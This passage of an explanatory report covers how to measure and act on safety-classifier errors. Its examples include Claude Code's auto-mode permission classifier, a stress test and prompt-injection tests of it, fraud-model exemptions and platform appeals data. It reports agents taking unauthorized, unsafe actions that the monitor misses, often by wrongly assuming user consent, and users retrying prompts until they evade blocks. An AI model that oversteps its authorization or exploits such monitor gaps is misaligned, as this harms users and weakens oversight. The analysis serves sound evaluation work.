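In *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates*, Zhou, Xie and Liu (2026) use a model judge to help choose which items people label. Their method decides whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or neither. An operator comparing two versions of a classifier faces a similar decision. The standard allocation for minimizing variance rarely selects items the judge is confident about. If the judge is wrong about one that is selected, that item gets a very large weight, so every bet has to stay small in case this happens. In their tests, this allocation needed more labels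 as the judge's accuracy rose from 93.3% to 99.9%. Their method sets a minimum chance of selection for each item, proportional to how much the judge could have overestimated it.

None of these methods corrects for wrong labels or a biased sample. If precision changes during the review, Howard and colleagues' confidence sequence bounds the average precision so far, which may differ from the current precision.

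### Warnings, blocks and account bans

B and C depend on what the operator does with a flag. A warning costs a harmless user very little, but many violators will ignore it. A ban prevents future violations too, but a wrongly banned customer may lose work, data and access to a paid service. The following costs are invented, in units of one wrongful block:

| Action | Harm averted if right | Cost if wrong | Bar compared with doing nothing | Bar compared with the next milder action |
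|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 10 | 0.1 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Block | 50 | 1 | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Account ban | 200 | 500 | 71% | 77% |

The last column applies when the operator can choose between actions. It uses the same formula, with B as the extra harm averted and C as the extra loss if the operator is wrong. Banning a user averts 150 more units of harm than blocking the exchange, and a mistaken ban loses 499 more units than a mistaken block, so the threshold is 499/649.

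With errors weighted this way, even the top score band doesn't clearly justify a ban, because its precision is estimated at 82% with an interval that extends down to 73%. That precision is also measured per exchange, while a ban applies to an account, and several flags on one account aren't independent evidence of a violation. The operator would therefore need to review a sample of the accounts it proposes to ban.

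### Checks by language and user group

A classifier can meet the required precision overall but fail to meet it for one group of users. Suppose 290 of the day's 5,800 flags are from users in Indonesia and only three of those are violations, a precision of 1%. A random sample of 300 flags would include about 15 from Indonesia, most likely with no violations among them. Finding none is compatible with a precision of up to 18%, so the sample wouldn't reveal the problem. Reading all 290 would take under two and a half hours.

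Checking many groups creates more chances for error. If 20 groups all fall just short of the bar, about one of them will pass a 95% test by luck. Using a 99.75% bound for each group keeps the chance of any such mistake below 5%.

Precision can also look acceptable in a group whose members are wrongly blocked far more often than other users. In the earlier example, biology questions are 1% of harmless traffic and the classifier flags 3% of them, which is 3,000 false flags a day. If it also flags 100 real violations about biology, precision there is 3.2%, above the 2% bar. But a student who asks 50 harmless biology questions a week would have a 78% chance of being blocked at least once that week. The tenth block probably harms that student more than the first, because by then the service is becoming useless for the course. A limit on each group's false-positive rate protects such users in a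 way that a single value of C doesn't.

### Low recall and the alternative to blocking

Recall doesn't appear in the cost rule. Suppose a classifier catches only 100 of the day's 1,000 violations and makes 500 false flags. If B is 50C, its net benefit is 100 − 500/50, or 90 violations a day. That is much less than the 700 in the running example but still positive, so an operator with no other protection should use the classifier. The main exceptions are when it costs too much to run or people take more risks because they believe it protects them.

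Recall matters when the classifier replaces another safeguard. Suppose an old filter stops 900 violations and 20,000 harmless exchanges a day, and the running example's classifier would replace it. The switch would let through 100 more violations a day but block 15,000 fewer harmless exchanges, so it is worthwhile only if B is less than 150C. An operator that compared the new classifier only with having no filter would miss this trade-off.

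### Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for approval before it ran commands or changed files, unless they bypassed all checks. In auto mode, the classifier discussed earlier decides the riskier approvals.

In March 2026, Anthropic published a false-positive rate of 0.4% and a miss rate of 17%. The miss rate came from 52 real dangerous actions that somebody had noticed. If the cases are independent, the 95% intervals are 0.29% to 0.54% for the false-positive rate and 9% to 30% for the miss rate. The 6.6% miss rate for the classifier's first stage can't come from a single count of the 52 cases, because three misses would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic may have averaged several runs, which would reduce the noise from the classifier but wouldn't add any cases.

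These rates are enough to apply the cost rule. The ratio of recall to the false-positive rate is 83/0.4, or about 208, so if B is 50C, blocking is worthwhile when at least one tool call in about 10,000 is dangerous. At the pessimistic ends of both intervals, a recall of 70% and a false-positive rate of 0.54%, the threshold rises to about one in 6,500. B is probably much more than 50C, since a wrongful block usually causes one retry and a correct one may save a production database. A larger B would lower the threshold proportionally.

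That calculation compares using auto mode with having no checks. Anthropic wrote in the same post that whether 17% is acceptable depends on the alternative. Auto mode is a large improvement for users who bypass all checks, but arguably a step backward for those who read every request carefully.

By August, Anthropic had evidence about how carefully people read. Users approved 97% of permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions started with the checks bypassed. Anthropic also had a research vendor recruit 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected 143 of these (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The published counts give the full comparison:

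| | Tester rejected | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 |

This is strong evidence that the classifier beats an inattentive reviewer on obvious dangers. The testers also became less attentive, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. They added little as a second check, since they rejected only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed. Requiring both approvals would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

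The testers had less at stake than developers working on their own code, so real users may do better. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands the study used. If there were only a few dozen, the classifier's 89% is much less certain than if each of the 1,053 trials had used a different command. The study also didn't measure how often the testers or the classifier rejected harmless commands.

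Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans from 14 August 2026, and in October announced the same change for most Claude apps. Unattended runs that start a new session on Anthropic's cloud also begin in auto mode whenever it is available, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). The realistic alternatives for these runs are to proceed without checks or to stop and wait for a person.

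Anthropic's other comparisons are weaker. Its figures for serious harm in flagged sessions, 6.3% with manual approval and 2.4% in auto mode, depend on how often the pipeline flagged each kind of session, as explained earlier. Users also weren't randomly assigned to a mode. Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems, so the manual sessions may have involved more dangerous work.

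Trajectory Labs tested three Claude models in auto mode with 720 prompt injection attacks each, and none succeeded. But with auto mode's checks bypassed, the average success rate was only 0.09%, which would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. Because the models resisted nearly all the attacks without the checks, the test could show little about how much protection the classifier added.

### An independent stress test

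In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode in April on requests with deliberately ambiguous scope. They wrote 128 prompts for four kinds of maintenance task and listed exactly what the user had authorized in each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted 253 state-changing actions. A model judge checked each action against the list, and a person who reviewed 50 of its verdicts agreed with 44.

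| Actions | Unsafe actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All 253 | 81.0% of 142 | 19.8% of 111 |
| The 160 that the classifier reviewed | 70.3% of 91 | 31.9% of 69 |
| Low-impact settings | 88.1% of 67 | 9.2% of 65 |
| High-impact settings | 74.7% of 75 | 34.8% of 46 |

The 95% interval for the overall miss rate is 73.8% to 87.4%, after accounting for some actions coming from the same prompt. This is far above the interval around Anthropic's 17%.

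Part of the gap arises because Anthropic's 17% is a miss rate for the classifier itself, while the other figure also counts actions that auto mode lets run without review. Of the 253 actions, 93 (36.8%) never reached the classifier, and 51 of those were unsafe, so even a perfect classifier would have left a miss rate of 36%. But the classifier also missed 70.3% of the unsafe actions it did review, so the unreviewed actions explain only a small part of the difference.

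Most of the difference between the two results comes from the difficulty of the cases. Ji and colleagues placed authorized and unauthorized targets side by side, whereas Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented, and requests with an ambiguous scope test that same judgment.

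Both miss rates can be right, because a miss rate is an average over different kinds of dangerous action. Suppose one in ten dangerous actions in ordinary use resembles the ambiguous ones in the stress test, and auto mode misses 81% of these and 10% of the rest. The overall miss rate would be 0.1 × 81% + 0.9 × 10%, or about 17%. If half of a team's dangerous actions were of the ambiguous kind, its miss rate would be about 45%. Ji and colleagues likewise attribute the difference to the workload rather than to an error in Anthropic's measurement.

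The stress test also shows why precision alone can't justify a classifier. Of the 49 actions that auto mode blocked, 27 were unsafe, a precision of 55%, which would meet almost any threshold for blocking. But the classifier blocked 30% of the unsafe actions it reviewed and 32% of the harmless ones, so across the four tasks combined, a block was no evidence that an action was unsafe. Precision was high only because most of the actions reviewed were unsafe. The classifier did distinguish unsafe actions from harmless ones on one task, canceling computing jobs, where it blocked 47% of the unsafe actions and 10.5% of the harmless ones.

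Vickers and colleagues recommend comparing any test with both intervening in every case and never intervening. Of the 111 actions that the classifier reviewed and allowed, 64 were unsafe. When allowed actions are this likely to be unsafe, the cost rule favors stopping all of them for a person to check, although this helps only if that person reads more carefully than the paid testers did.

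## Measuring errors once blocking has begun

Once the estimated error rates are low enough, an operator can turn on blocking, but the operator then stops collecting some of the data used to make those estimates. In shadow mode, every flagged exchange continues to its end, so reviewers can see how the model answered and what the user did next, whereas blocking ends the exchange when it is flagged.

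### What a blocked exchange no longer shows

*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) uses bail decisions to describe the general difficulty. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases them. Released defendants aren't a random sample of all defendants, so a prediction tool's error rate among them may not hold for those kept in jail.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that standard corrections for biased samples often fail here, even if the data record everything the decision-maker knew. A classifier that blocks everything above a fixed threshold is an extreme case, because there are no observed outcomes above the threshold to reweight.

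Errors are easier to measure for safety classifiers than for bail decisions, because the labels come from applying a written policy to content. If the policy covers what users ask for, reviewers can label a random sample of blocked prompts and estimate precision much as they did before blocking began. If the policy covers what the model produces, some of the evidence is missing. A classifier that reads only the prompt stops the model before it answers, so nobody knows whether the model would have refused anyway. When a tool call is blocked, there is a record of the command but not of the effects it would have had.

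Unflagged exchanges still run to their end, so operators can keep searching them for misses. But recall becomes harder to interpret once people react to blocks. Suppose each of the 1,000 daily violations in the running example comes from a different person, who now rephrases the request until one version gets through. If the classifier has an independent 80% chance of catching each attempt, people need five attempts on average. The day's log then contains 4,000 true flags and 1,000 misses. Recall is still 80%, and precision has risen from 14% to 44%, yet all 1,000 people eventually got a violating answer. An operator should therefore also measure how many blocked users later obtain one.

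### Widening enforcement in steps

The operator can start by blocking only the highest-scoring exchanges. In the running example, about 600 flagged exchanges a day score above 0.9, with a precision of about 82%. The operator blocks these and keeps the old threshold of 0.5 in shadow mode, so the other 5,200 flagged exchanges still run to their end. The operator can then see full outcomes for the next score band before blocking it too.

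The shadow band can also show whether violators are adapting. If they learn to score just below 0.9, precision between 0.7 and 0.9 will rise above its earlier 12%. Violators who learn to score below 0.5 won't appear in either band.

Blocking for only a random 10% of users limits the damage further, to about 60 blocks a day, of which 11 are wrong. The operator should randomize by user rather than by exchange, because otherwise a blocked user could resend the same prompt and probably succeed. The other 90% of users serve as a comparison group. If the blocked group produces more flags per user, people are retrying, and if its members use the service less, some are leaving. The comparison is less informative about attackers, who can switch to an account outside the blocked group.

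Meta (2025) describes a similar sequence for Facebook. New automated tools first log what they would have done, and people check those decisions on current content. After launch, Meta monitors the number of actions, the number of appeals and the share of appeals it grants. If an AI tool's numbers look abnormal, engineers send a sample of its recent decisions to human labelers, or retire the tool if it is clearly broken.

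Before launch, the operator should write down the conditions for returning to shadow mode. Suppose a bug doubles the false flags above 0.9 from 108 to 216 a day. Total flags in that band rise from 600 to 708, which is easy to notice if chance alone moves the count by about 24. In a 10% rollout, blocks rise only from 60 to 71, and chance moves that count by about 8. The alarm for these conditions should use flags from all users, since the classifier still scores everyone. Its limits should come from the daily variation in the shadow log, which is usually larger than chance alone would produce.

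A jump in flags may also mean an attack is under way, which is the worst time to stop blocking. A sensible rule is to review 50 of the new flags, which takes 25 minutes, and revert only if precision has fallen below the bar. In this example, the bug lowers precision to 69%, so it might still be worth blocking while engineers fix the bug.

### Letting a random share of blocks through

The payments company Stripe faced the selective labels problem with its fraud model. Manapat, in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, explains its solution:

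1. The model scores each payment and decides whether to block it.
2. If the decision is to block, the system lets the payment through anyway with a known probability, such as 5%.
3. The system logs the score, the original decision, the probability and what it finally did.
4. Once cardholders have had time to dispute charges, analysts weight each payment by one over its chance of going through, as in the search for misses.

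In Manapat's invented example, 100,000 of a million payments score above the threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, and 4,000 turn out to be fraudulent. Each payment let through represents 20 that scored above the threshold, so the model flagged an estimated 80,000 frauds, and its precision is 80%. Another 10,000 frauds score below the threshold, so recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%.

The recall calculation works because cardholders report fraud on payments that went through. A safety operator rarely gets equivalent reports, so it can use random exemptions to estimate precision but not the number of misses.

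Exemptions also help with training the next model. Manapat describes retraining a fraud model after its predecessor had been blocking payments for a year. The method and features were the same, but the new model did much worse in validation. Manapat attributes the drop mainly to the earlier model's blocks, which had changed the data, rather than to fraudsters adapting, which is a common explanation. A company can use exempted payments, weighted as above, to train new models and test any number of them on the same data.

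Stripe later made exemptions more common near the threshold, where the model was least certain, and very rare for the highest scores. A safety operator could do the same for a mild harm such as spam. Suppose the running example's classifier blocks requests for spam before the model answers. These are ten days of flags:

| Score | Flags | Chance of exemption | Let through | Spam produced | Weight | Estimated violations |
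|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 35,000 | 2% | 700 | 21 | 50 | 1,050 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 17,000 | 1% | 170 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Above 0.9 | 6,000 | 0.5% | 30 | 25 | 200 | 5,000 |
| Total | 58,000 | | 900 | 66 | | 8,050 |

Estimated precision is 8,050/58,000, or about 14%, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 16%. Without the weights it would be 66/900, or 7%, because most exemptions come from the lowest band. The exemptions let through 66 pieces of spam and 834 harmless requests that the classifier would otherwise have blocked.

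Very small exemption probabilities make the estimate unstable, as very small selection probabilities do in the search for misses. Stripe's first chart of precision and recall over a rolling 90 days jumped around because payments with very small exemption probabilities, and therefore large weights, entered and left the window.

Retries are also a problem because a fraudster may try the same card ten times. If each attempt had a separate 5% chance of exemption, at least one would get through 40% of the time. Manapat recommends making one exemption decision for the whole payment session. Chatbot users can easily start a new conversation, so a safety operator would do better to exempt accounts for a fixed period. Exchanges from the same account aren't independent, so the confidence interval should allow for clustering.

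### When no violation may go through

Manapat suggests that a risk team might allow $10,000 a month in deliberate fraud losses. No operator could accept a similar allowance for nerve agents. If the classifier in the running example guarded against them, a 1% exemption from blocking would let through about eight of the 800 correctly flagged requests every day, or nearly 3,000 a year.

Reviewing blocked content is the simplest substitute, and it is enough to estimate precision when the prompt alone determines the label. When the label depends on the response, the operator can replay the prompt on the same version of the model in a closed environment, where no user receives the response and an agent's commands affect only a copy of the system.

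Models don't always give the same answer, so each prompt needs several replays. The copied system may also lack whatever made a command dangerous, such as a live customer database, and a replay can't show what the user would have done next. Replaying a request for weapons information may create dangerous text, so access to the results has to be tightly restricted.

The operator could instead hold a small random share of the exchanges it would have blocked until a person has read them, then release the harmless ones. This shows how users who would have been wrongly blocked continue the conversation, but it delays the exchanges and lets through any violations the reviewer misses.

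The operator can also keep a second classifier in shadow mode. Reviewers can then look for mistakes where the two classifiers disagree, as at Uber. However, comparing the two classifiers' recall on this traffic would be biased against the first, because once attackers have learned to evade the first classifier, the traffic contains an unusually large share of violations that it misses.

### What appeals can and cannot measure

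Once blocking begins, appeals from people who think a block was wrong provide evidence that shadow mode lacks. The overturn rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, depends on who appeals as well as on how often the classifier is wrong.

Suppose the running example's classifier makes 5,000 wrong blocks and 800 correct ones a day. If 10% of wrongly blocked users appeal and 2% of violators do, there are 516 appeals, and 97% of them should succeed. If 2% of wrongly blocked users appeal and 20% of violators do, there are 260 appeals, and 38% should succeed. In both cases, the false-positive rate is 0.05% and 86% of blocks are wrong.

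Meta's figures for content removed from Facebook in the EU in the first half of 2025 show how misleading the overturn rate can be:

| Reason for removal | Removed | Appealed | Restored after appeal | Overturn rate | Restored share of removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 1,577,212 | 41,393 | 38,730 | 94% | 2.5% |
| Hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 22,804 | 12% | 2.5% |

The overturn rates differ by a factor of eight, but Meta restored the same share of removals in both categories. The percentages are approximate because some appeals and restorations concern removals from earlier periods. Even if Meta decided every appeal correctly, the share of wrongful removals could be from 2.5% to nearly 100% for cybersecurity and from 2.5% to 81% for hateful conduct, depending on how many of the unappealed removals were wrong.

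Meta also publishes an "automation overturn rate", the share of automated actions that it later reversed, which was 4.1% for Facebook and Instagram combined. Meta calls it only a rough indicator, because it restores some content for reasons other than error and never reverses some of its errors. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese, so all 24 languages were above the overall figure, which presumably includes many automated actions of other kinds, such as account closures. The differences between languages may reflect how readily people appeal as much as how well the classifiers work.

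Appeals are more useful for noticing changes. In *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, Davy examines a quarter in late 2024 when Meta's actions against nudity and sexual content roughly doubled. Total appeals stayed level, but successful appeals more than doubled, which suggests that at least some of the extra removals were mistakes. Davy warns against calculating precision from such counts, because some people and groups are more willing to appeal than others. In 2019, an expert panel commissioned by Facebook said that reversal rates shouldn't be the only public measure of accuracy.

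Outside appeals bodies see an even more selective sample. Appeals Centre Europe (2026) states in its *Transparency Report* that it disagreed with social media platforms in 59% of the nearly 3,000 cases whose content it could review. The figure for removed content was 52%, but the sample is too selective to show that half of all removals are wrong. In another 7,378 cases, the centre found for the user by default because platforms didn't supply the content. Counting these default decisions would raise the overturn rate from 59% to 88%, even though the centre didn't review the content in those cases.

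An operator can measure the bias in its appeals by having reviewers label a random sample of blocks and recording which ones users appealed. This gives an estimate of how often users appeal wrongful blocks and how often they appeal correct ones. As long as those two rates don't change, the operator can use appeals to track the error rate among blocks between reviews without labeling more of them. Like user reports, appeals remain almost useless for measuring misses.

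### Error rates under the EU Digital Services Act

Article 15 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online intermediaries, requires companies to report how many complaints they received and how many decisions they reversed, as well as the accuracy and error rate of their automated moderation. Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break the accuracy figures down by official EU language.

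*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) added a standard template that names accuracy, precision and recall. The largest platforms first used it for the second half of 2025. Davy calls the accuracy information published under the law so far "essentially meaningless" and points out that neither the law nor the template defines the metrics.

Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected the first results. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine what share of the tested items were violations:

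share of violations = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The last column of this table applies the formula to the published figures:

| Platform | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | at most about 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | at most about 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
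| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
| YouTube | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |
| YouTube (ads) | 97.7% | 96.3% | 99.96% | about 59% |

If each row describes a single test, the platforms measured their classifiers on very different mixtures of content, so their precision figures aren't comparable. Recall was lowest in the three rows where violations were rarest, and violations are also rare in ordinary traffic. Snapchat's numbers can't all describe the same set of decisions, because a classifier with that precision and recall would be at least 89% accurate, which is higher than the accuracy Snapchat reports. Averaging over several systems could explain the mismatch.

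TikTok's 93.8% recall may actually be the share of violating content that automation handled without human review, since Social Media Today reports TikTok as giving the same number for that share. If so, it covers only violations that TikTok found, like YouTube's 94%. An implied share of violations as high as 96% fits this explanation.

Taken literally, YouTube's recall means its automated systems caught about one violation in 700. Trujillo and colleagues say the gap between this and the 99.96% for ads raises questions about how to interpret the figures. They also found that Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube gave results by country instead of by language, and that Pinterest gave neither breakdown.

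Even basic counts of moderation actions disagreed. YouTube reported taking about 30 million on its own initiative under its terms of service, excluding ads, but the EU's public database of individual decisions contained only about 170,000. Trujillo and colleagues couldn't tell which count was more accurate.

Zornetta (2026) notes a long-standing criticism that such reports serve public relations more than accountability. Zornetta sees the audits required by Article 37 of the law as an important response to disclosures that outsiders can't verify. To check an error rate, an auditor would have to find out how the platform drew its sample and who labeled it, then relabel some of the items independently.
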